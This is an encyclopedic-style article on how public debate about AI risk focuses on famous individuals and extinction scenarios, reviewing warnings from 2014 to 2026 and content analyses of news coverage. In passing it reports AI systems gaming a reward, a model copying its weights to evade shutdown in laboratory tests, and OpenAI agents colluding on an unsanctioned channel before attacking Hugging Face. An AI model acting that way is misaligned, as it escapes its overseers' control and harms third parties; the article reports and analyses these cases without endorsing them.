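# Public debate about AI risk: its focus on personalities and on machines that kill everyone

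## How AI risk became a public argument

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk is the possibility that AI systems will do serious harm, because people misuse them or because the systems behave in ways nobody intended. Computing pioneers such as Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener worried that people might lose control of thinking machines. The public argument began only in 2014, drew in company heads and governments in 2023, and reached a mass audience in 2026.

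Two complaints about the public argument over AI risk recur. One is that people argue about the famous individuals who issue or dismiss the warnings instead of weighing their reasons. The other is that the discussion keeps returning to a sentient machine that kills humanity. Neither complaint shows how large the danger is, since people can argue badly about a real threat.

### The basic terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. In the best-known AI example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a machine has the single goal of making paper clips. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington research institute Brookings, lays out the steps. The machine takes resources from every other activity to make more paper clips, and people try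 to stop it. Because it can't make paper clips if it is stopped, it comes to protect its own survival and treats the people as a threat. It does this without hatred or any other feeling, and it probably wins because it is much smarter than they are.

Superintelligence is AI that is much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. A chess program does not qualify, because it beats people only at chess. In 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell wrote about AI that could both outwit financial markets and invent things faster than human scientists.

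Present harms are the damage AI already does or is about to do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped produce, found signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations, such as writing, but no effect on employment overall.

Misuse is harm that people do deliberately with AI, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write scam messages. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. Brookings gives the example of developers who trained an AI system to play a racing game by rewarding it for points. They assumed that a high score meant winning the race, but the system learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of hurrying to the finish.

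Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. An example would be an AI system that copied itself to servers its developer could not reach and kept running after the developer tried to shut it down. Researchers have seen part of this behavior in the laboratory, where a model copied code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to new servers after they had presented these to it as its own. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless judged in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for real loss of control. They also found that some experts think loss of control is implausible, while others think it could realistically end in human extinction. These experts disagree because they have different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

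These terms overlap, and much confusion in the debate comes from treating them as mutually exclusive. Misuse and misalignment are causes of harm, while "present" and "existential" describe its timing and size. AI-written fraud is both misuse and a present harm. Starting a pandemic with an AI-designed germ would also be misuse, and it could be an existential risk even if every machine involved did exactly what its user asked. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons.

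### Frames and agendas

In the study of news, a frame is the angle from which a report presents an issue, which makes some causes, victims and remedies stand out. In September 2026, after employees of the AI company Anthropic had warned in public that AI might wipe out humanity, two left-wing American publications ran very different headlines on the same news. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, cast technology executives as the culprits, who grow rich while the public overlooks data centres and AI weapons. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* presented the AI systems as the danger and aggressive regulation as the remedy.

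Agenda-setting is the influence of coverage on which issues people and governments think are important. It depends on how much space an issue gets, whatever the angle. The two headlines frame AI in opposite ways, but both suggest to readers that AI is among the things to worry about this week. They would not have had that effect if the editors had given the space to hospital waiting lists instead.

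### 2014 and 2015: famous names and a closed meeting

The argument behind the 2014 warnings dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could design better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Bostrom's book developed this argument at length. Public endorsement by famous people was new in 2014.

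*Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) reported that Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, told a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014 that AI could be humanity's biggest existential threat. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* opened by likening Musk to Tony Stark, the inventor who becomes Iron Man in the comics and films. It also reported his remark that HAL 9000, the sentient computer of the *Space Odyssey* films, would be a puppy dog compared with what might be coming. Early coverage thus already gave grounds for the complaints that the debate focuses on personalities and on machines that kill everyone, although the same article also reported Musk's call for governments to begin regulating AI.

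Hawking followed in December. When an interviewer asked about new software that helped him to speak, he answered that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* included his reasoning that a machine could redesign itself ever faster, and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not keep up. It also included a reply from Rollo Carpenter, who had built the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter expected people to stay in charge for a good while and thought that nobody could know whether a smarter machine would help us, ignore us or destroy us. The article briefly presented both men's reasons, but its headline gave only Hawking's name and his warning.

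In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit that Tegmark had co-founded, brought AI researchers to Puerto Rico to discuss AI risk. The Greek news site Reporter.gr, drawing on a *Washington Post* article, reported that about 80 people came, including the founders of the AI company DeepMind and three future founders of OpenAI, and that Bostrom was at the centre of the discussion. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) explains that the organisers admitted no journalists and forbade participants to repeat one another's remarks without permission, to keep the talk candid.

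The public got an open letter asking for more research on making AI robust and beneficial. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge research centre, reported that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed, including Russell, all three DeepMind founders and Google's Peter Norvig. Musk and Hawking signed too. The letter was new because people who built AI were now saying publicly that its safety was a proper subject for research. But the arguments that had persuaded them remained private, so outsiders had only a short request and a list of names to go on.

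### 2022 and 2023: ChatGPT and two open letters

For some years afterwards the subject attracted only bursts of attention, such as when Musk and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg quarrelled publicly in 2017 and when a Google engineer claimed in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anyone could now type a question to a capable AI system and form an opinion from first-hand experience. By the following spring, a US senator had warned that the country was not ready, Italy had banned ChatGPT and campaigners had complained about OpenAI to the Federal Trade Commission. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that the debate had grown much louder and harder to follow. Its reporter admitted she had spent months wondering how to cover the talk of extinction at all, since the business executives she wrote about wanted to know whether AI could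 improve customer service.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Other AI development could continue, and the signatories wanted researchers to focus on making existing systems safer and more accurate. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose one if companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check.

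The letter covered more than its reputation suggests. It raised four questions, about machine-made propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace us, and the loss of control of civilisation. Its notes cited Bostrom's book and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues that many critics of extinction talk regard as a founding text. It also called for new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, and labels to distinguish synthetic material from real. Coverage was narrower. Fortune (2023) built its first-day headline on Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and a count of over 1,100 signatures, while the Future of Life Institute itself invited its newsletter readers to join Wozniak and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures, but no leading company paused.

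Objections to the letter came within days from several sides. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI danger, thought it did not go far enough. Rich Harang, a security specialist at the chipmaker Nvidia, advised people to spend time on existing risks, including security flaws, environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. A *Los Angeles Times* article that same week argued that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, kept saying he was scared of his company's product because fear was good marketing. Critics have since often conflated Harang's argument about priorities with the newspaper's argument about motive.

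Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) among the signatories, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Meta's leaders did not sign. The people in charge of building the technology had not signed a warning about extinction before.

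The statement was deliberately short. Its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might open up discussion. Because the statement included no mechanism, probability or policy, people who disagreed about all three could sign it. But this also left readers with almost nothing to assess except who had signed, so the statement, intentionally or not, invited the kind of argument about people that the first complaint describes.

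That argument began within the week. The Irish Times' *Forget Skynet, AI is more likely to terminate low-pay jobs* (2023) observed that many of those warning of a *Terminator*-style disaster had a financial stake in AI's success, and suggested that vague talk of existential risk shifted responsibility to politicians. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Lajoie and Sridhar, who both work at Bengio's Quebec research institute, Mila, feared that attention to a rogue superintelligence would distract from more pressing harms. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had tried to forestall this objection in the press release, where he listed misuse and misinformation as immediate risks and asked governments to confront the threat to human existence as well.

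### 2025: Paris changes the subject

Governments took up AI risk in November 2023, when Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Governments at the summit also commissioned the series of scientific reviews that Bengio chairs. A second meeting followed in Seoul in May 2024, and AI risk was now a regular item on diplomats' agenda.

At the third meeting, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, policymakers moved away from existential risk, a shift Brookings welcomed. This signaled to the public that governments thought the risk of extinction could wait. India, the next host, called its event the AI Impact Summit. The scientific reviews moved in the opposite direction. The 2025 edition had covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on risks that arise with the most capable systems, leaving the broader concerns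 to other bodies, including a United Nations panel.

Brookings considered the turn in Paris wise because money and attention were limited and because it believed AI firms were not close to building a system that could threaten people. The first reason still holds, but the second was a forecast that now looks wrong.

### 2026: an incident and a wave of alarm

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, communicated on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

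OpenAI disclosed a break-in in late July, but its scale became clear only on 26 August, when METR, an independent evaluator, published its findings. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) noted that earlier accounts had mentioned one or two agents. Before the incident, the public case for misalignment had rested on arguments, laboratory tests and small oddities such as the racing game. Now it also included a real attack with a victim. The attack required neither superhuman intelligence nor emotion, both part of the familiar picture of dangerous AI. As The Nation pointed out, the agents showed no such intelligence, and the excitement in their messages is no evidence that they felt any. How close the incident came to something worse is a matter of judgement. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that her impression, an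 informed one, was that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

The risk of human extinction from AI returned to the front pages in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Brumfiel (2026), in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, wrote that fears had surged within a week, and the radio programme On the Media covered the heated debate in *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*. *America’s great AI freakout has begun*, a *Wall Street Journal* story published in Hindustan Times, reported that the fear had reached a new audience, people at Bible study groups and family dinner tables who had never followed the subject. It also noted that few experts in the industry expected AI to cause human extinction.

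## What news coverage of AI risk contains

In most of the samples that researchers have examined, human extinction appears in a small share of news articles about AI, far behind jobs, politics, privacy and discrimination. British articles about generative AI in 2023 are an exception. Most of these counts are therefore evidence against the complaint that public debate cannot get past machines that kill everyone, at least as a claim about the quantity of news coverage. The most recent count stops in December 2025, so it does not cover the alarm of September 2026.

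### How a content analysis works

Content analysis turns a body of articles into numbers. Researchers first draw a sample by choosing outlets, dates and a rule for what counts as an article about AI. The rule matters because a keyword search can return many articles that are not mainly about AI. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) searched twelve English-language news organisations for "AI" or "artificial intelligence". AI was a main topic of only 8,924 of the 48,201 articles they found, which included some about Air India.

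The next step is coding. The researchers define a list of categories, and coders read each article and record every category that applies. For a report on a new chatbot, they might record both "economic benefit" and "threat to privacy".

Two or more coders then label some of the same articles, to see whether they agree. A plain percentage of agreement is misleading when a category is rare. Suppose that each of two coders ticks "extinction" for 5% of articles, purely at random. They will still agree on about 90% of the articles, because both leave the box empty most of the time. Many researchers therefore report Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for chance:

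alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when coders always agree and about 0 when they do no better than guessing. Two coders who each ticked 5% of the articles at random would disagree on 9.5% of them. If they instead disagreed on 5%, alpha would be only about 0.47, even though they agreed on the other 95%.

Recent studies cover tens of thousands of articles, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers use a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to label most of them. They check the model's labels against a smaller set of articles that people have labeled. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. The F1 score combines the two and runs from 0 to 1.

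A content analysis cannot show whether a warning is true, why an editor ran it, how many people read it or how it affected their opinions. It can also hide differences in emphasis, because an article that mentions extinction only in its last paragraph usually counts the same as one entirely about extinction.

### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) covers earlier reporting in the *New York Times*. From the more than 3 million articles the newspaper published between January 1986 and May 2016, Fast and Horvitz extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers labelled each paragraph. They rated how closely it concerned AI and how optimistic it was, and ticked hopes and concerns from a list that included losing control of powerful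 AI systems. The workers agreed 97% of the time on whether a paragraph had to do with AI, but only 70% on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic.

Fast and Horvitz also had to decide how many of the three workers must tick a concern before it counted. They tested this on one concern, military uses of AI, by checking the paragraphs themselves. Requiring one tick caught all the cases they knew of, but about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Requiring two ticks made every label right but missed 41% of the cases. They settled on one tick, partly because the specific concerns were rare. Even with this lenient threshold, loss of control came up only 231 times in thirty years.

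Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. Coverage of AI was lowest in 1995 and rose steeply from 2009. The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s, and "doomsday" was among the newspaper's index terms most closely associated with AI between 2010 and 2015. Fast and Horvitz found a similar rise in posts on Reddit. The worry was therefore growing well before ChatGPT, although it may still have been rare if it started from a very low level.

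### The last year before ChatGPT

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examines 208 articles published from 1 July 2021 to 30 June 2022 in three American dailies: 100 from the *Wall Street Journal*, 60 from the *New York Times* and 48 from the *Washington Post*. The sample included only articles whose title or first paragraph dealt with AI. Three graduate students coded 40 variables, with alpha scores generally above 0.80.

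Threats to humanity's existence appeared in only a few of the 208 articles. Mass job loss, another large fear of the 2010s, appeared in five. The most common complaint was that AI did not work very well, with 53% of articles mentioning its shortcomings. Concerns about power, regulation and oversight followed at 27%, and bias and inequality at 25%. A looser category, "unforeseen risk, or run-away train", covered 9%, so a researcher who defined loss of control broadly might have reported a larger number. Nine articles in ten focused on the present. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and writers who used it tended to criticise it as hype.

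The period even includes June 2022, when the Google engineer claimed that LaMDA was sentient. In a *Washington Post* opinion article about the claim, the writer wondered whether people had "spawned something we cannot govern". The *Post* was the most critical of the three newspapers, but Vicsek and colleagues judged that such gloom was a very minor part of its coverage too.

An article's tone depended heavily on whom it cited. Of the 52 articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% were mainly positive, compared with 12% of the 41 articles that cited nobody with a stake. Among articles that cited both kinds of people, 46% were mainly positive. People with a stake included university researchers describing their own systems as well as company staff.

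This does not prove that the sources caused the tone. A journalist covering a product launch has good news to report and will naturally call the maker, while one covering wrongful surveillance may quote campaigners or nobody. Journalists could also supply the criticism themselves. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake, 38% of those in the *New York Times* still focused mainly on drawbacks, compared with 7% in the *Wall Street Journal*. If these newspapers were biased that year, the bias came from people promoting their products and hardly at all from people predicting the end of the world.

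The sample ends five months before the release of ChatGPT and almost a year before company heads signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, so it includes no coverage of either event. Vicsek and colleagues think "doomsday hype" probably grew afterwards.

### Twenty-seven countries, 2022 to 2024

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covered the period that the American study missed. The researchers used GDELT, a database of online news from around the world, to find English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024, and managed to download 42,853 of them from national news sites in 27 countries. The language model GPT-4o picked out the articles that described some effect of AI and summarised every harmful effect it found. That left 16,312 articles with at least one harm. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries into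 categories, with an agreement score (alpha) of 0.97, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

| Category of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | lost jobs, election misinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | breaches of privacy, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | sexual deepfakes, violent material |
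| Existential | 7.2% | extinction, loss of control, misalignment |
| Environmental | 1.9% | energy and water use |

Existential risk came fifth of the six categories, with about 1,180 (7.2%) of the 16,312 articles that reported a harm. Its share of these articles was 9.0% in Europe and 6.7% in North America, and it was lowest in Africa. The category made up just under 3% of all the AI articles. The share that discussed extinction was smaller still, because the category also includes misalignment and wars that might follow from a loss of control.

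One comparison supports the critics. Articles on existential risk outnumbered those on environmental damage by almost four to one, even though data centres were already using a great deal of power and water. Allaham and colleagues were puzzled by how little environmental coverage they found.

These percentages are approximate. GPT-4o's F1 score was only 0.60 across the full set of twelve categories, so the researchers kept only the six in which it found at least 70% of the true cases. Existential risk therefore ranked fifth out of six. When checked against human coding, GPT-4o had put 14.6% of the summaries in a plainly wrong category. The researchers also failed to download about three-quarters of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls. These weaknesses could easily move existential risk up or down a place or two, but they are much too small to raise it from 7% to the level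 of societal risks, which half of the articles mentioned.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

The same three researchers used the same database and dates to study six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). They analysed 12,385 articles that reported harms, nearly two-thirds of them American. This time they took their categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges dozens of earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o performed much better with these categories, scoring 0.90.

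The MIT list has no separate category for existential risk. It puts extinction under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", together with systems that are merely unreliable or hard to understand. This category appeared in 20.1% of the American articles, ranking fourth of seven, and in the other countries its share ranged from 14.4% in Australia to 21.4% in Israel. The 27-country study put existential risk at 6.7% for North America over the same months, which suggests that most of the American articles in the broader category concerned ordinary failures.

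What outlets meant by AI safety also depended on their politics. Allaham and colleagues sorted American news sites by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. In their coverage of AI safety, sites on the right tended to write about AI annihilating humankind or taking control of civilisation, while sites on the left tended to write about weak products, such as a chatbot whose guardrails users could easily break. The 27-country figures show a smaller gap in the same direction, with 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets mentioning existential risk, compared with 6.8% from left-leaning ones.

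The two sides were similarly split over misuse, a leading concern of both that appeared in 43.1% of articles on the right and 36.2% on the left. The right worried about officials using AI to suppress conservative opinion, while the left worried about AI spreading far-right propaganda. Outlets with similar counts can therefore tell their readers opposite things. These loyalties can also change. In September 2026, for example, the left-wing Nation attacked "AI risk deniers".

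### Britain in 2023

*A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for the complaint. Graves-Sandriman collected 240 British articles from March to December 2023 that had "generative AI" or a similar phrase in the headline or opening. She searched the full texts for words linked to various themes and checked the hits by hand, discarding those where the writer denied the idea or was discussing something else. The two specific concerns that stood out were misinformation and AI as an existential threat.

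So extinction could come near the top of the list, at least in one country and one year. Those ten months included the extinction statement and Britain's AI Safety Summit, when the subject was as prominent as it had ever been. Her method also counts passing mentions. An article on AI in schools that refers once to an "existential threat" adds to the total, whereas a coder looking for its main subject would have put it under education. Words that presented generative AI as revolutionary appeared in 63.8% of the articles, and positive words were more common than negative ones, even though the writers paid much more attention to concerns than to benefits.

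For *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, Roe and Perkins (2023) gathered 671 British headlines about AI from January to May 2023 and sorted them into themes that they developed as they read. They described the coverage as complex and at times paradoxical, with some headlines presenting AI as a solution to society's problems and others presenting it as a danger. Vicsek and colleagues list this among the studies suggesting that risks became more prominent in coverage after ChatGPT, but they also cite an analysis that found positive coverage was still more common than negative coverage.

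A study of headlines leaves out the rest of each article. A coder who read only the headline of the BBC's 2014 article on Stephen Hawking would record a warning of extinction and miss the disagreement reported in the full text. But many people never open the article, and for them the headline is the better guide to what they saw.

### Gloom without extinction

News coverage of AI can be negative without mentioning human extinction. Piper and Pearman compared AI news in North America, China, India and the Middle East between January 2022 and September 2024. They used two language models to classify each article's tone and identify the moral of its story. North American articles about AI had a 33.1% chance of being negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions.

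Morals that urged caution were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American articles about AI than in those from elsewhere, but most of this gap went with a more negative tone in North American news generally. To test whether North American journalists were unusually afraid of AI, Piper and Pearman took a further 4,000 articles that their search had caught but that were not really about AI. The North American ones were even more negative, at 40.8%. Once the researchers allowed for the general difference in tone, the gap in cautionary morals shrank to 5.0 points. The morals most typical of North America concerned scepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias. Several of these are faults of people and companies, and none depends on the idea that AI will try to kill people.

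Piper and Pearman did not count mentions of extinction. The two models often chose different keywords for their morals, so the broad contrast between regions is more reliable than the ranking of any single word. Piper and Pearman's study shows what was normal in the period, but not whether AI news was becoming more negative. They cite *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) as evidence that it was.

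Other researchers have described the storylines in AI news instead of counting its topics. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) summarises a scheme by Gilardi and colleagues (2024) that has four storylines: existential risk, effective accelerationism (the view that AI should advance as fast as possible), immediate societal risks, and balanced risks. The scheme is useful because it treats doom as one storyline among several and includes enthusiasts, whom people who complain about the focus on killer machines tend to overlook. It does not measure how much of the news each storyline fills.

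João Magalhães and Rik Smit read AI coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo*. They call what they found "mediated technological drama", according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. In this drama, governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over AI, and journalists are characters too. The underlying message in all three newspapers was that AI is bound to transform society, though nobody knows how. Magalhães objects that this sense of inevitability serves the big technology companies, and that newspapers should have given more room to people who have long called for radical resistance to how AI is developed and rolled out.

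All three newspapers also compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Such a comparison can bring existential fear into an article about a new regulation or a company's quarrel with its regulators, and a coder who records only the main topic will miss it. The summary gives no figure for how often the newspapers made these comparisons, so the study shows that the theme recurred across three countries but not that it was common.

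### The rise to 2025

The most recent figures come from *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026), which examined all 387,051 articles that the *Wall Street Journal* published from 2016 to 2025. Shen counted an article as AI-risk news if it contained at least one AI term and at least one word from a list that included "danger", "fear" and "crisis". Such articles rose from 0.31% of the newspaper's output in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with the steepest growth after 2022.

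That is a 25-fold increase, but the rule also includes many articles that have nothing to do with AI risk. A report that a chipmaker's shares fell on fears of a recession would count. Shen grouped the articles into 18 topics and read 20 articles from each, then dropped four topics in which fewer than five of the 20 discussed any harm from AI. The 7.70% still includes articles from those four topics, so it is best read as an upper limit.

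Shen then matched the other 14 topics to the MIT categories by similarity of wording. They matched privacy and security, misinformation, misuse, and socioeconomic and environmental harm, but none matched the category that contains misalignment and loss of control. The *Journal* did cover that subject, and one headline quoted in the study is about a "godfather of AI" who still feared human extinction. But such articles were apparently too few, or too varied in their language, to form a topic. Readers of this business newspaper encountered AI risk far more often than they had ten years earlier, mostly in forms other than extinction.

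Shen's data end eight months before METR published its findings on the attack on Hugging Face and nine months before the surge of fear in September 2026. The share of articles about extinction was very probably higher that autumn than in any of these samples, but it is unknown how much higher it was or for how long.

### Why the counts differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from calculating percentages of different totals. The same 1,180 articles make up 7.2% of the articles that report a harm from AI and under 3% of all articles about AI. They would be a tiny fraction of everything the outlets published, so a writer can make extinction look prominent or negligible by choosing which figure to quote.

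Definitions have a similar effect. "Threat to humanity" is narrower than "loss of control", which is narrower than "AI system safety". The outlet also matters. In the 2021–22 sample, 50% of *Washington Post* articles focused mainly on the downsides of AI, compared with 27% in the *Wall Street Journal*. The year probably matters most. Samples that end in mid-2022 come from a time when few people had used a chatbot capable enough to worry them, while a sample from 2023 includes coverage of the open letters and the British summit.

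An average over a long period can also hide a short burst of coverage. Suppose newspapers publish the same number of AI articles each month, and extinction features in 2% of them for eleven months and in 40% during the twelfth. The figure for the year is about 5%, which fairly describes the newspapers' output, but someone who paid attention to AI only in the twelfth month would correctly remember hearing about extinction often.

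### Share of articles and share of attention

None of these studies recorded how many people read each article. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because the complaint is partly about what the public notices, and a few popular articles can account for much of what people read.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that 5 of every 100 articles about AI concern extinction, and that each draws ten times as many readers as an ordinary article. If an ordinary article has 1,000 readers, the 95 ordinary articles get 95,000 readings between them and the five on extinction get 50,000. Extinction then accounts for 5% of the articles but about 34% of the reading. In general, if *p* is the share of articles and each of them draws *k* times the usual readership,

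share of reading = *pk* ÷ (*pk* + 1 − *p*)

In the 27-country study, extinction's share of articles was just under 3%. If each of those articles drew ten times the usual readership, extinction would account for about 22% of the reading. With a 5% share of articles, each extinction article would need 19 times the usual audience to bring the subject to half of all reading. If readers found the subject far-fetched and only half as many opened the articles, that 5% share would account for 2.6% of the reading.

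Editors give dramatic warnings from famous people prominent places and large headlines, so it is plausible that these warnings have some advantage. The size of that advantage has to be measured, and the tenfold figure should not be treated as an estimate of it. The counts also leave out most of the places where people hear about AI, such as films, television, podcasts and social media.

The claim that newspapers wrote about little except extinction is wrong for 2022 to 2024. In those years, English-language articles that reported harms from AI were about seven times as likely to mention societal risks, such as lost jobs and election misinformation, as to mention extinction. Extinction may still have received most of the public's attention, then or in the autumn of 2026, but showing this would require readership figures.

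## What it means to reduce a debate to personalities

The complaint that people argue about personalities instead of reasons can mean at least four things: a few people do most of the talking, reporters write about those people instead of the subject, audiences accept or reject a claim because of who made it, or opponents attack the speaker without addressing the claim. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a group of unknown scientists could spend a debate insulting one another, and a famous researcher could give a lecture that explains every step of the argument.

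### A test for each complaint

| Complaint | Test |
|---|---|
| A few people do most of the talking | Count the speakers. What share of the coverage do the top few have? |
| The story is about the people | Delete the biography and the quarrel. Can a reader still tell what the claim is and why anyone believes it? |
| A name stands in for a reason | Replace the name with "someone". Does any support for the claim remain? |
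| Critics attack the person instead of the claim | Suppose every criticism of the person is true. Is the claim any less likely? |

The tests for names and for attacks need care, because the evidence for some claims depends on who makes them. When a researcher reports what her colleagues say in private, outsiders cannot check it, so her honesty and her access to those colleagues are part of the evidence. When she predicts what AI systems will do in 2030, she can give her reasons, and anyone can judge them without considering her job. When she proposes a law, she has no more say than any other citizen, though she may know better how companies would evade it. If a critic shows that she never met the colleagues, readers have reason to doubt her report about them, but not her prediction.

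### Lessons from political news

Communication researchers use the word personalisation for presenting an issue through individuals, their characters and their quarrels. They have studied it mainly in political news. Peter Van Aelst, Tamir Sheafer and James Stanyer reviewed this work in *The personalization of mediated political communication* (2012) and found that the word covered two things. Individualisation is a focus on single politicians instead of parties and institutions, including cases where a few leaders get attention at the expense of other politicians. Privatisation is a focus on politicians' private lives and characters. A newspaper that quotes a minister on tax every day but never mentions her family is engaging only in individualisation. Scholars had measured personalisation in so many ways that it was hard to say whether it was growing.

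Telling a story through individuals can affect whom the audience blames. In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), Shanto Iyengar reported experiments with American television news. Viewers who saw a story about one poor person tended to hold poor people responsible for poverty, while viewers who saw figures and trends tended to hold society and government responsible. Coverage that presents AI through one executive may likewise lead people to blame his character for choices that competition would push any successor to make.

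News can also treat politics as a contest, describing who is ahead and what tactics each side is using. Joseph Cappella and Kathleen Hall Jamieson gave some people news of this kind and others news about the issues, and found that contest coverage made people more cynical about politicians (*Spiral of Cynicism*, 1997). If the same holds for AI, a report that presents a safety warning as a move against a rival company will encourage readers to look for the motive and skip the argument. But these experiments dealt with a mayoral election and a fight over health care, and readers may react differently to executives, whom they don't elect.

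### Who speaks about AI

In 2018 the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford, studied how the British press covered AI. More than half of the articles focused on new industry products and 12% mentioned Elon Musk, according to New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*. That is a lot for one man who was then best known for cars and rockets. But the 12% covers any mention, not just quotations, so it would include an article that only compared someone else with Musk.

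More recent counts come from CARMA, a company that sells media monitoring and analysis. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* summarises its study of 12,000 articles from 2025, which covered 500 leading outlets in 37 markets. Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, repeated the exercise for CARMA with 6,006 articles from January to June 2026. Both divided up the coverage of AI company heads:

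| Company head | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | 33% | 28% |
| Elon Musk (xAI) | 27% | 30% |
| Jensen Huang (Nvidia) | 13% | 10% |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | 9% | 4% |
| Satya Nadella (Microsoft) | 5% | 3% |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | 4% | 17% |

The shares of the ten people on the 2026 list add up to 100%. Musk's 30% is therefore his share of the attention those ten received, not the percentage of AI articles in which he appeared.

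A standard measure of concentration turns such shares into the number of equally prominent people who would produce the same result:

effective number of voices = 1 ÷ (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

Here each *s* is one person's share. If ten people had 10% each, the result would be 10. CARMA's figures give about 4.7 for both periods. Amodei's share quadrupled, but coverage remained as concentrated as before. Sanchis links his rise to Anthropic's clashes with the US government over export controls and military AI, which also raised the company's share of coverage of AI companies from 4% to 17%. Some of the attention to Amodei thus came from a dispute over policy.

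CARMA also sorted the leading commentators into groups. Chief executives made up 43% in 2025. Sanchis writes in her summary that they made up almost half in 2026, but her chart shows 30%, plus 25% for other senior executives. The chart also shows regulators at 22%, academics at 14% and trade unions at 1%. The unions' share is very low given that job losses were the most common objection to AI in the same coverage, apart from a broad category of ethical concerns.

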